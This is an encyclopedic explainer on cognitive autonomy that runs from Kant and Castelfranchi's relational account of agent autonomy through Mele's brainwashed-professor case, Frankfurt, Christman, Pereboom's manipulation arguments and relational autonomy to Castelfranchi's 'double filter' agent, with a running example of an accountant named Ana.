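# Cognitive autonomy: how far an agent's choices are independent of other agents

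## What autonomy means, and what an agent can be independent of

Cognitive autonomy is an agent's control over its own beliefs and goals when other agents, including its designer, try to shape them. Philosophers have discussed the idea mainly for people, asking for instance whether someone whose values were implanted by another person can still choose freely. In the 1990s, computer scientists applied a version of it to software agents, programs that carry out tasks among other programs and people. The same issue arises for language models, programs trained to continue text, which developers now also run as agents that read, write and act. Much of the subject concerns when a mind is free from outside control, how learning can lead an agent away from its designer's rules, and what it means for an agent or a society to give itself norms.

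### From the Greek city to the will

The Greek *autonomos* joins *autos*, "self", to *nomos*, "law", and means having one's own laws. Greek writers called a city autonomous if it lived under its own laws rather than those of a foreign power. The noun "autonomy" entered English in the early seventeenth century, according to the dictionary entries that the computer scientist Andrea Omicini collected for his students in *On Autonomy*. The political sense survives in phrases like "autonomous region".

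Immanuel Kant applied the idea to the will instead of the city in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). For Kant, a will is autonomous if the moral law it obeys is one that it gives itself as a rational being. That law is a categorical imperative, a command that holds whatever a person happens to want, so she can't make up any law she likes. "Keep your promises" binds everyone, but adding "if you want customers to return" would limit it to people who want customers. Kant called the opposite of autonomy heteronomy, in which a will takes its law from outside itself, even from the things it desires. His shopkeeper who gives correct change only because it is good for business acts heteronomously, although nobody is ordering him to do it.

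The ordinary modern sense is looser. One of the dictionaries Omicini cites defines autonomy as "freedom from external control or influence", with no mention of law. A drifter who acts on every impulse, and whom nobody hinders, is autonomous in this sense but heteronomous in Kant's. Research on agents mostly starts from the ordinary sense. In that research, an agent is heteronomous if its rules or goals come from someone or something else. Its appetites count as its own, though this is open to question if another agent put them there.

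### Agents, goals and norms

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) repeats a broad textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Ana, an accountant at a shipping firm, is an agent by this definition, and so is the program that scans her invoices. A belief is something the agent takes to be true, for example that the board meets on Friday. A goal is a representation of how things should be, for example that the accounts reach the board before the meeting.

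The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, warns against equating goals with desires, since a goal can also come from a duty or a request. An agent also doesn't have to pursue every goal it has. For example, Ana may have the goal that the harbour stays open during a storm but be able only to hope that it does. For Castelfranchi, a goal becomes an intention once the agent has decided to act on it and has formed a plan. An intention has two parts, the intended result and the action meant to achieve it. Ana intends *that* the accounts be ready, and for that purpose she intends *to* work late on Thursday.

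A decision rule is the procedure that takes an agent from its information to a choice. Ana's might be to pay any invoice under 500 euros that matches an order. A decision rule needn't mention a goal. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Irina Spiegel (2024) quotes the standard computer science account of an agent as a function from sequences of percepts to actions. The invoice program fits that account without representing a goal.

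A norm is a rule about correct behaviour that an agent can break. The thesis *Norm-based distributed controllers in a Multi-Agent System* uses this definition for self-driving cars. Traffic controllers cannot steer these cars directly, so they issue rules and fine the cars that ignore them. A locked gate isn't a norm, because cars can't disobey it. For Ana, the duty to report suspected fraud is a norm.

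One more term is needed before autonomy itself: goal adoption, which means coming to have a goal because another agent has it. Castelfranchi writes it roughly as

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

Here x is the adopter, y the other agent and p the state of affairs that y wants. The formula means that x has p as a goal relative to ("R") x's belief that y has p as a goal. The adopted goal depends on that belief. If Ana wants the accounts ready only because her manager does, her goal lapses when she learns that he no longer cares.

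An agent can adopt another agent's goal for different motives. Castelfranchi distinguishes altruistic adoption from adoption for private gain, as when a baker adopts a customer's goal of having bread because the baker wants to be paid, and from cooperation, in which two agents depend on each other to achieve a shared goal. He also counts obedience to orders and norms as adoption, provided the agent could have refused and had its own reason to obey.

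### Autonomous from whom, and about what

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation. It is now usually stated as "x is autonomous from y with regard to p", where p is a goal or an action. The question "Is Ana autonomous?" therefore can't be answered without specifying from whom or what, and with regard to which goal or action.

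Ana's manager lets her check the invoices in any order but sets a Friday deadline, so she is autonomous from him with regard to the order but not the deadline. She is also autonomous from him with regard to the layout of the accounts, because he has no power over it, but she is not autonomous from the tax office, which prescribes every column. Her autonomy therefore depends on both the matter in question (p) and the other agent (y). Castelfranchi's later slides add context as a further variable. In the week of an audit, for example, Ana's manager may also dictate the order of the invoices.

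The y in the formula can be the physical environment. The simplest kind of thermostat does whatever the temperature makes it do. Castelfranchi argues that an agent with goals has some independence even from its stimuli, because what it does depends on how it interprets them and on a state that does not exist yet. When it rains, one person goes indoors and another goes out to cover the seedlings. Social autonomy is autonomy from other agents, and it is the kind at issue when someone tries to change another's mind. Omicini holds that autonomy makes no sense for an individual in isolation. That seems too strong if autonomy from the environment counts, but it is right about social autonomy, which needs at least two agents.

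Researchers disagree about how dependence relates to autonomy. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, treat the two as opposites, so an agent that must get a resource it needs for a goal from another agent is not autonomous from that agent for that goal. They add that membership of an organisation restricts an agent but can also supply powers and resources that increase its autonomy. Ana has to follow the firm's procedures, but the firm's subscription gives her access to shipping records she could not afford alone.

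In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe object that independence is only a practical stand-in for autonomy. For them an agent is autonomous if it generates its own goals, even if it depends on others to achieve them. Ana cannot finish the accounts if the software supplier's servers fail, but her goals are still her own. They regard autonomy in this sense as absolute, something an agent has or lacks, while independence comes in degrees. The relational form can accommodate most of this disagreement, since "autonomous with regard to reaching p" and "autonomous with regard to having p as a goal" are separate claims, but it does not settle which of them should be called autonomy.

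### The ladder of autonomy

Castelfranchi's main distinction is between executive autonomy and goal autonomy, also called motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy can choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set. An agent with goal autonomy has its own goals and adopts others' goals only for its own reasons. Work on software agents often splits executive autonomy in two, making planning a separate level, and adds norms as the highest level.

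| Step | What the agent decides | What others decide | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive autonomy | How to carry out each task | The goal and the plan | Her manager lists the invoices and their order; she picks the method of checking |
| Planning autonomy | Which tasks to do, and when | The goal | Her manager wants accounts by Friday; she draws up the schedule |
| Goal autonomy | Which goals to have or adopt | The norms in force | She decides whether to take the assignment or leave the firm and retrain |
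| Norm autonomy | Which norms to accept, obey, break or issue | Which norms they put to her | She rejects a house rule on booking costs as dishonest and proposes another |

The largest jump is from planning to goals, because an agent on the lower two steps can be extremely clever and still serve a purpose it had no part in choosing. Luck and colleagues explain what this jump requires by distinguishing goals from motivations. A goal specifies a state of affairs to bring about, while a motivation is a standing preference that gives rise to goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. Without motivations, every agent would have to get its goals from another agent, and no goal would have an origin. In their account, autonomous agents are those that generate goals from their own motivations.

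Individuals and societies can both have norm autonomy, the top step. An agent's norm autonomy is its capacity to recognise a norm, accept or reject it, obey or violate it, and issue it to others. A society's norm autonomy is its capacity to make and change its own laws, knowing that they are its own, which is roughly what the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis meant by a society that institutes itself. Either can exist without the other. The residents of an occupied town may weigh each of the occupier's decrees and ignore some, although the town makes none of its laws. A self-governing club can have a member who follows every rule out of habit and has never considered doing otherwise.

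*Autonomous agents with norms* (1999) distinguishes three levels of norms: private norms, contracts and conventions. Ana's rule never to sign a document on the day she reads it is private, her confidentiality agreement is a contract with one other party, and the general expectation that accountants don't take gifts is a convention. An agent can have a great deal of say over its private norms and almost none over conventions.

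Cognitive autonomy concerns how an agent acquires its beliefs and goals and who controls that process, so it is not a fifth step on this ladder. It does not require isolation. *Adjustable Autonomy* (van der Vecht, 2009) defines autonomy as control over external influences on one's decision-making, and describes simulated firefighters built on that principle. One part of each agent's reasoning determines how incoming messages and observations affect its beliefs and goals, and another part then makes the decision. The agent can change its attitude to others to allow them more or less influence, as the fire brigade's coordination requires. A firefighter that follows a commander's orders in this way gives up some independence but still controls how much.

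### Operating without a user

Most current writing on AI agents uses "autonomous" in a narrower way. Feng and colleagues define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever issues the initial request, whether a human or another AI system. They distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that developers can choose the level separately from the agent's ability, they imagine an agent with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) at every level, and vary only how the user takes part. An operator plans the research and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch.

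The request comes from the user at all five levels. The definition does not depend on whose goal the agent is pursuing, so a system can reach the highest level without having more than planning autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that can only call a calculator but has high autonomy because it runs all day in the background without supervision. It would be odd to say that this program has goals. Conversely, an employee who asks her manager's advice every hour has low autonomy on this scale, even if she took the job entirely for her own reasons.

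Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no accepted definition of "AI agent". They describe autonomy much as Feng and colleagues do, as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. They treat the capacity to form and pursue objectives separately, as goal-directed behaviour. The company definitions they quote are also about carrying out tasks. OpenAI's agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's are systems in which language models keep control over how they accomplish tasks. Both definitions leave the choice of task to someone else.

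This usage is older than language models. A US military planning document for 2011 to 2036, which Omicini quotes, distinguishes automatic systems, which follow a path given from outside, from autonomous ones, which choose their own behaviour to reach "a human-directed goal". Even at the document's highest level of autonomy, "fully autonomous", the machine receives its goals from humans and turns them into tasks.

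Spiegel reports that philosophers object to calling such machines autonomous because it confuses autonomy with automatism, since an automaton moves by itself but somebody else prescribed its movements. She doesn't think the line is sharp, because learning algorithms work more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does. The objection still holds against definitions that only count how often a human steps in, because a machine that runs unattended may still be doing what somebody prescribed beforehand.

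### The designer as another agent

The designer, meaning whoever fixed an agent's initial goals, decision rules or learning procedure, counts among the "other agents" because "x is autonomous from y" does not limit when y acted. Castelfranchi lists evolution, engineering, learning, adoption from others and reasoning as sources of goals, and he marks goals that someone writes into an agent from outside as involving "no real choice". Unlike evolution, which has no purposes and so is not another agent, a designer has purposes and can install them without first giving the agent a belief to assess or an order to refuse. That is more power than a manager has over Ana. Leaving the designer out would also make goal autonomy too easy to achieve. By the test of Luck and colleagues, a robot that generates goals from a built-in curiosity is autonomous even if an engineer chose that curiosity to suit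 a client. The robot fails the stricter condition that Omicini takes from Castelfranchi's 1995 paper, that an agent's own goals must not derive from another agent's will. One could object that no artefact could ever meet this condition, and perhaps no child whose parents were determined to shape its goals could either. But autonomy holds with regard to a particular p, so an agent may owe its first goals entirely to its designer and still become autonomous from the designer with regard to a belief or a way of choosing that it acquires later.

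## A thought experiment about a professor with implanted values

A newborn or a newly built agent has no earlier goals to override. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele described the opposite situation, in which someone replaces the values of an adult who has spent years forming her own. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth puts many things ahead of philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years, and she is confident that long days in the office would make her life worse. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann.

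After failing to persuade Beth, the dean secretly hires psychologists, who trace Ann's productivity to the way she ranks her values. He also hires brainwashers, who install that ranking in Beth and erase whatever competes with it. Beth now works as much as Ann and likes it. The change surprises her, but when she examines her new life critically, she approves of it, as Ann would. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and that Beth is heteronomous in a large part of her life.

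Beth hasn't adopted the dean's goal in Castelfranchi's sense, because she doesn't know he has it. If he lost interest in publications, she would keep working.

Ann and Beth now match in the respects that bear on how they choose, so if only one of them is autonomous, the difference must come from their pasts. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, uses "externalism" for the view that the past can make this kind of difference to moral responsibility. An agent's internal condition is everything true of her psychology at a time, except how she came to be that way. Externalists hold that two agents can act from the same internal condition and differ in responsibility because they came to be in it differently. Internalists deny this. The same dispute exists about autonomy, and Beth is a test case for both sides.

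### Acting on the desire one wants to act on

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known internalist account in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Sider defines its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as spend Sunday on an article. A person's will is the desire that actually produces her action. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt showed that a person can have a second-order desire without the matching volition. He imagined a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

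On Frankfurt's account, a person's will is free if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. An unwilling addict fails this condition because he wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, but his desire for the drug moves him instead. A wanton, Frankfurt's term for someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him, doesn't have a free will either. In later work, Frankfurt required a person to identify with her desire wholeheartedly.

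Beth meets these conditions. She wants to write on Sunday, that desire moves her, and she is glad that it does. Frankfurt accepted such verdicts. In a passage from 2002 that Mele quotes, he wrote of a person who is wholeheartedly behind a desire that, as far as his moral responsibility is concerned, "it really does not matter how he got that way". His only further requirement was that the person's attitudes be well integrated with the rest of his psychology. But the brainwashers removed Beth's competing values, so she may be better integrated than most people. If they had left half of her old values in place, she would be torn about her weekends and might fail Frankfurt's test. The test therefore has the odd result that more thorough interference could leave her more autonomous.

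Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), group Frankfurt's account with other "coherentist" accounts, on which a person governs herself if her motive fits the mental state that represents her point of view. That state may be a higher-order desire, a judgement about what is worth doing or a long-term plan. The state's origin is irrelevant on all these accounts, so Beth can meet the conditions of each if the brainwashers change the right state. Buss and Westlund also describe accounts that require a person to respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. Beth could meet this requirement too, since she would stop writing if the building caught fire and can still see the case for a holiday.

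Frankfurt's view also faces a regress. If a first-order desire needs approval from a second-order one, the second-order desire seems to need approval too, and so on. Frankfurt first replied that a decisive commitment ends the series, and later that it is enough to be satisfied with one's motives, in the sense of feeling no restlessness or resistance towards them. Satisfaction stops the regress, but it doesn't answer the objection about manipulation, because Beth is satisfied with her implanted values.

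Frankfurt's best defence is that everyone's values depend partly on things they didn't choose. Ann presumably owes some of hers to her parents and teachers, whom she didn't choose. He thought people take responsibility for the sources of their actions by identifying with those sources, whatever caused them. A critic who thinks Beth's past disqualifies her therefore has to explain which pasts disqualify a person and why Ann's doesn't.

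### Conditions on how a person came to her values

Gerald Dworkin, who also developed a hierarchical account in the 1970s, added a condition he called procedural independence. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) describes it as concerning how people come to identify a desire as their own. For Dworkin, a person is autonomous with regard to a desire if she identifies with it and nobody has influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to her, as hypnotic suggestion, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence do.

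Beth meets the first half of Dworkin's condition but not the second. The condition doesn't require her to make up her mind alone. Dworkin held that someone who wants the discipline of a monastery is no less autonomous for wanting it, provided that he came to want it in an acceptable way. Dworkin therefore needed a principle for telling influences that subvert a person's critical faculties from those that improve them, and he said a mere list would not do. Brainwashing clearly subverts those faculties, but a strict schooling or a persuasive friend is harder to classify.

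John Christman proposed a test that replaces the list with the person's own reaction. In his 1991 version, a person is autonomous with regard to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. The second alternative extends the test to influences that a person never notices, such as a gradual change of opinion. Beth turned down the dean's arguments, so she would surely have resisted his brainwashers if she had noticed them, and by this test she isn't autonomous with regard to her new desires.

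The result is less secure than it seems, because it depends on when Beth considers the procedure. Halfway through, with many of her old values already gone, she might welcome the rest. Christman can answer that the procedure itself inhibits self-reflection, but then he needs a way to recognise what inhibits it, which was Dworkin's difficulty. The test may also exclude too much, since a boy who would have resisted every stage of learning to love the piano can grow into a pianist whose love of music is his own.

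By 2009, Christman was asking about the person's present attitude to the desire. According to Natalie Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, his test is whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected critically on how it arose. She is alienated if she judges the desire negatively or has a negative emotional reaction to it. The pianist passes easily. If somebody showed Beth the dean's files, she could be furious with the dean and still love her work, in which case she wouldn't be alienated from the desire. Christman requires that the reflection not be distorted, so Beth's result also depends on whether reflection guided by implanted values counts as distorted.

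Mele's own condition of 1995 doesn't rely on Beth's reaction. He described a set of circumstances that together are enough to make a person heteronomous with regard to a value:

1. She came to have the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life.
2. As a result, she is practically unable to give it up.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She has no other attitudes, past or present, that would support her identifying with the value, except ones that came from the same sort of bypassing and that she can't give up either.

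Beth is heteronomous by this standard if her new values are too deep for her to give up. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove his craving is not heteronomous, because he arranged the treatment. Ann may be just as unable to give up her devotion to philosophy, but nothing bypassed her when she acquired it. The condition also explains the difference between the dean's two attempts. Beth could reject his arguments because they worked through her capacity to assess reasons.

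The condition rules out a certain kind of past but doesn't require an agent to have a past. Mele explains why with a character called Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and a strong ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, he sees no reason her values couldn't be her own from the first moment, even though she has never acted before. He takes no position on whether she is possible.

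### When the earlier self matters

In his later work Mele has mostly asked when manipulation removes moral responsibility. The condition that he now defends applies to an agent who performs some action A. The agent isn't responsible for A if all of the following hold:

1. For years, until the manipulation, his values ruled out his acquiring even a desire to do such a thing.
2. He was morally responsible for having those values.
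3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values so that A attracts him.
4. Because of the change, either he cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or the only values that enable him to do otherwise also come from the manipulation and are radically unlike the erased ones.

It isn't clear that Beth satisfies the first clause. She ranked philosophy below other things, but nothing in her old values ruled out wanting to work a twelve-hour day before a deadline. Mele has a more extreme case that does fit, which De Marco and Cyr retell in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Chuck deliberately made himself wholehearted about cruelty and now enjoys killing. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While Sally sleeps, psychologists replace her values with Chuck's but leave her memory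 intact. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. Many people will blame Chuck and not Sally. Beth's work harms nobody, so her case tests intuitions about autonomy with less interference from intuitions about blame.

Small children are harder to judge, because they have no long-standing values for anyone to override. Mele imagines Mickey, a kind boy who is just old enough to be responsible for a kind act, and Mike, a little rascal who does the same act only because manipulators replaced his values with kind ones overnight. Mele's four clauses don't cover Mike, but Mele is still strongly disinclined to give him credit. Michael McKenna objects that whatever values a child starts with are "just dumb luck", so how the child got them can't matter to the first acts for which the child is slightly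 responsible.

Mele replies by reversing the manipulation. If manipulators gave Mickey the rascal's values and he was cruel the next morning, blaming him would seem unfair. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his actions and adjusted his behaviour, which gave him some control over his values, though less than responsibility requires. This reply depends on Mickey's short history, so it doesn't help with an agent whose manipulator finished shaping it before it existed.

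### From manipulated agents to ordinary ones

Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and morally responsible even if determinism is true. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Pereboom's argument is about responsibility, but Buss and Westlund point out that some philosophers make a similar argument about autonomy. These philosophers argue that we don't govern ourselves if events outside our control fully determine our motives, and that cases of mind control only make this easier to see.

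Pereboom set out his four cases fully in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and revised them in 2014. In each case, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions. For instance, he responds to reasons and endorses the desire that moves him.

- Case 1: Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and they know that it will lead him to decide to kill White.
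- Case 2: Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he will later reason in this way.
- Case 3: Plum grows up in an egoistic society that instils the same tendencies in him.
- Case 4: Plum acquires the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world without any manipulator.

The argument then has two premises:

1. In Case 1, Plum is not morally responsible for killing White.
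2. No two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility.
3. Therefore, Plum is not responsible in Case 4.
4. Therefore, since Plum in Case 4 is an ordinary agent in a deterministic world, compatibilism is false.

The first two lines are the premises and the others are conclusions. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 because causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does, as they do in the other three cases.

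Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), gets there in one step. Diana is a goddess who knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws. She wants a certain event to occur thirty years from now, so she creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will develop into a man, Ernie, who will perform an action A that brings the event about. She never interferes again. The argument runs:

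1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for A.
2. With regard to freedom and responsibility, there is no relevant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

Mele set out this argument without committing himself to its conclusion. The case poses a difficulty for the historical conditions above. Nobody erased any of Ernie's values, and he developed all his capacities in the normal way, so nothing bypassed them. He can also grow up without resisting the development of any of his desires. Ernie's values could therefore be as much his own as Ann's by the standards of both Mele and Christman. They would not be his own by the stricter condition that Omicini draws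 from Castelfranchi, at least where they derive from Diana's will.

### Hard-line and soft-line replies

A hard-line reply denies premise 1 in either argument, so it accepts that the manipulated agent can be responsible. McKenna gave the best-known version in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008). He accepts the comparisons in premise 2 but works from Case 4 back to Case 1. An open-minded inquirer who starts with Case 4 has no decisive reason to say that an ordinary determined agent isn't responsible, because that is the point in dispute, so she should be agnostic. If nothing relevant changes from case to case, she should also be agnostic about Case 1, so Pereboom isn't entitled to premise 1.

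To make this easier to accept, McKenna points to some new parents and religious converts, whose values change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. People don't usually excuse them for what they do next. In earlier work he suggested that a manipulated adult may be fully responsible for her later behaviour but responsible for fewer things than other people. On this view Beth would be responsible for her articles but not for being a person who lives for them. That seems right about the articles, but accepting it means conceding the point that matters most for autonomy, since the dean chose for her to be such a person.

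According to De Marco and Cyr, John Martin Fischer suggests that our intuitions about manipulated agents track a loss of autonomy, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. If he is right, the hard-line reply to Pereboom doesn't affect Mele's original verdict on Beth.

Philosophers who take a soft line deny premise 2. They accept that the manipulated agent isn't responsible and look for a difference between her and an ordinary agent. The difference may be that the manipulation bypassed her capacities, as it did Beth's, or it may lie in how her action is related to the manipulator. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff defends a more radical version, on which direct manipulation changes the causal process so much that Plum exercises no intentional agency of his own when he decides. Fischer takes a soft line on Case 1 and a hard line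 on Case 2, where all the interference comes at the start of Plum's life.

In the 2001 version of Case 1, neuroscientists produced each of Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, argued that this description leaves unclear what causes what, and that each coherent way of filling it in invites either a hard-line or a soft-line reply. For example, if the neuroscientists cause everything, it is doubtful that Plum is acting at all. The version with the button appeared later. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, thinks that Pereboom significantly weakened his argument in response to Demetriou and did not need to.

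A persistent worry about soft-line replies is that an opponent can construct a new case without the alleged difference. Ernie's case raises this problem for anyone who relies on bypassing. Anyone who relies on the manipulator's role faces a different case, from De Marco and Cyr, in which Natalie undergoes the same change as Sally because of a freak electromagnetic storm. If Natalie isn't responsible for killing her neighbour, her lack of responsibility can't depend on another agent's plans.

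The manipulator does matter for social autonomy, though. Ernie and an exact double who arose by chance may deserve the same praise or blame, but only Ernie is carrying out somebody else's plan. Natalie lost control of her values because of the weather, so no other agent governs her. Two people can therefore be equally responsible but differ in how autonomous they are from another agent.

A manipulated agent doesn't become responsible for a choice just because the choice was undetermined. In a variation on one of Mele's cases, De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a kind woman whom manipulators change as they changed Sally. Until the moment of choice, she could kill one twin, kill the other or simply lose consciousness. She kills one of them, and most people will still not hold her responsible, although nothing determined her choice. So cases like this are also a problem for philosophers who reject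 compatibilism but believe that people sometimes act freely.

### Relational autonomy

In nearly all these stories, other people appear only as a threat, and many feminist philosophers have thought that this distorts the subject. Stoljar's encyclopedia entry describes their early suspicion that autonomy was the ideal of the "self-made man", who needs nobody. Later writers tried to rescue the concept, and in 2000 Catriona Mackenzie and Stoljar collected such attempts in *Relational Autonomy*. "Relational" here means that people form and exercise their autonomy within social relationships, so that independence from others is not the ideal. Castelfranchi's formula, in which x is autonomous from y about p, is relational in a different sense.

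Relational accounts of autonomy can be causal or constitutive. On a causal account, parents, teachers and friends give a person the skills and confidence she needs to govern herself, and bad relationships can stunt both. On a constitutive account, facts about a person's relations with others are part of what autonomy is.

Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife shaped much of this debate. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, entertains his friends and moves to a new city for his job. She forms few interests of her own and considers them less important than his. She does all this willingly, so on Frankfurt's account she seems as autonomous as Beth. Unlike Beth, she was not brainwashed. If something is wrong with her autonomy, it may have come from years of ordinary expectations about wives, so looking for a single episode of bypassing would not reveal it.

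Westlund argues that an autonomous person holds herself answerable for the commitments that guide her actions, which means she is disposed to give reasons when other people challenge them. The Deferential Wife almost certainly lacks this disposition, because if she answers at all she gives her husband's reasons. But Westlund doesn't judge whether a person is autonomous by the content of her commitments. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and counts only one as autonomous because that woman is ready to take up other people's criticisms, even if they never convince her. This account is constitutive, since it defines autonomy partly by a person's readiness to answer other people.

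Beth does well on Westlund's test, provided that the brainwashers left her open to criticism. If an old friend asks why she has given up her free weekends, she can defend her new priorities as well as Ann could. So a test designed to detect excessive deference can miss secret manipulation.

Historical tests can fail in the opposite direction. Paul Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as an illness. She trusts him and the medical opinion of her time, so she doesn't resist as she loses confidence in her own judgement. Benson thinks she lacks autonomy because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does, although her ability to reason is intact. Beth has the self-confidence this woman has lost. Christman's 1991 test gives the result critics want for Beth but has trouble with Benson's case, because the wife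 did not resist.

Marina Oshana's account goes further beyond the individual mind by requiring an autonomous person to have actual power and authority over matters central to her life. On this account, a serf whose lord controls his daily affairs lacks autonomy even if he reflects clearly and approves of the arrangement. Beth has ordinary control over her working day, but she has little power over her priorities, which are central to her life, as long as the dean can call back the brainwashers whenever those priorities displease him.

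Individualists reply that relationships can cause a person to gain or lose autonomy without being part of what autonomy is. On their view, the person's own reflection still makes a choice autonomous, together with its history if Christman is right. The feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman takes this position, though she accepts that relationships are causally important. She considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious norms of marriage. If those norms are what the woman cares about most deeply after reflection, Friedman counts her choice as autonomous, though less autonomous than the choice of someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. She adds that coercive conditions make such reflection less reliable.

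Christman explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) that if nobody can autonomously choose a life under another's authority, then only ways of life that the theorist already finds acceptable count as autonomous. Since autonomy also protects people from paternalism, those who live under oppression might lose that protection too. This is a good reason to keep the content of a person's choices out of the definition. The individualist still has to deal with Benson's example of a gifted eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look" and spends much of her time and money on changing her appearance. She may endorse the standards she follows, and they are so deeply ingrained that she would probably not have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquire them.

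## Castelfranchi's agent, which others can influence only through its beliefs

In his 1995 paper, Castelfranchi describes an agent that controls which beliefs it accepts and whose goals other agents can change only by changing its beliefs. Mele's dean succeeded with Beth only because the brainwashers could change her values without convincing her of anything, which nobody could do to Castelfranchi's agent. Castelfranchi treats cognitive autonomy as a property of an agent's architecture, meaning its parts and how one part can change another. He therefore writes mostly about how the agent works now and little about its past.

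Omicini contrasts agents with the "objects" of object-oriented programming, a common style in which a program consists of units that hold their own data. An object controls its data but acts whenever another part of the program calls one of its procedures. An agent in Omicini's sense also controls when it acts. Only information crosses its boundary, so another agent can change its state only by telling it something. Castelfranchi's account covers what the agent then does with that information.

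### The conditions for full social autonomy

Omicini summarises Castelfranchi's conditions for a "fully socially autonomous" agent, which come to seven:

1. It has goals of its own, which don't derive from another agent's will.
2. It can decide between conflicting goals, both its own and those it has adopted.
3. It adopts goals from other agents, so others can influence it.
4. It adopts such a goal as the result of a choice between that goal and others.
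5. It adopts such a goal only if it sees this as a way to achieve some goal of its own.
6. Nobody can change its goals directly. Anyone who wants to change them has to change its beliefs.
7. Nobody can change its beliefs automatically either. Accepting a belief is a special kind of decision, which the agent takes on the basis of many criteria.

Castelfranchi requires an autonomous agent to be open to influence because he wants it to be social while remaining autonomous. In *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, Castelfranchi (2013) explains that an autonomous agent becomes social through goal adoption, which puts its skills and resources at the service of others. An agent that ignored every request would be hard to manipulate, but it couldn't trade, cooperate or follow a rule.

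For a similar reason, the agent needs a way to settle conflicts between its goals. Without one, it might pursue whichever goal arrived last, and anyone could then control it by being the last to give it a goal. In his 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi distinguishes logical conflicts, in which achieving one goal means failing at the other, from conflicts over a scarce resource such as time or money.

The conditions on changing goals and beliefs are the ones that protect cognitive autonomy. A manager who offers Ana a bonus respects these conditions, because he only gives her a belief about what will happen if she agrees.

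### One request and two filters

Castelfranchi calls this arrangement a "double filter" against influence. A message must first pass the agent's tests for belief. The agent then adopts the goal only if the new belief gives it a reason of its own to do so.

Suppose Tomas, who keeps the freight records at Ana's firm, writes to her at noon on a Thursday. His report to the port authority is due the next morning, and his figures don't balance. He asks her to go through them with him that afternoon.

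Castelfranchi names three guarantees of an agent's control over its beliefs: relevance, credibility and "introspective competence". In his 2011 lecture, he explains relevance as how useful information is for an agent's goals. Ana takes in few of the messages she receives, but she reads this one properly because it affects her plans for the afternoon.

Credibility depends on the source. Tomas should know when his own report is due, and he has been honest with Ana before. A stranger he recommended would be a harder case, because trust doesn't automatically pass from one person to the next. According to Castelfranchi, it does if the first person trusts the second as a judge of the third. Tomas's good opinion of an auditor gives Ana a reason to trust that auditor if she trusts his judgement of auditors, but not if she trusts him only to keep records.

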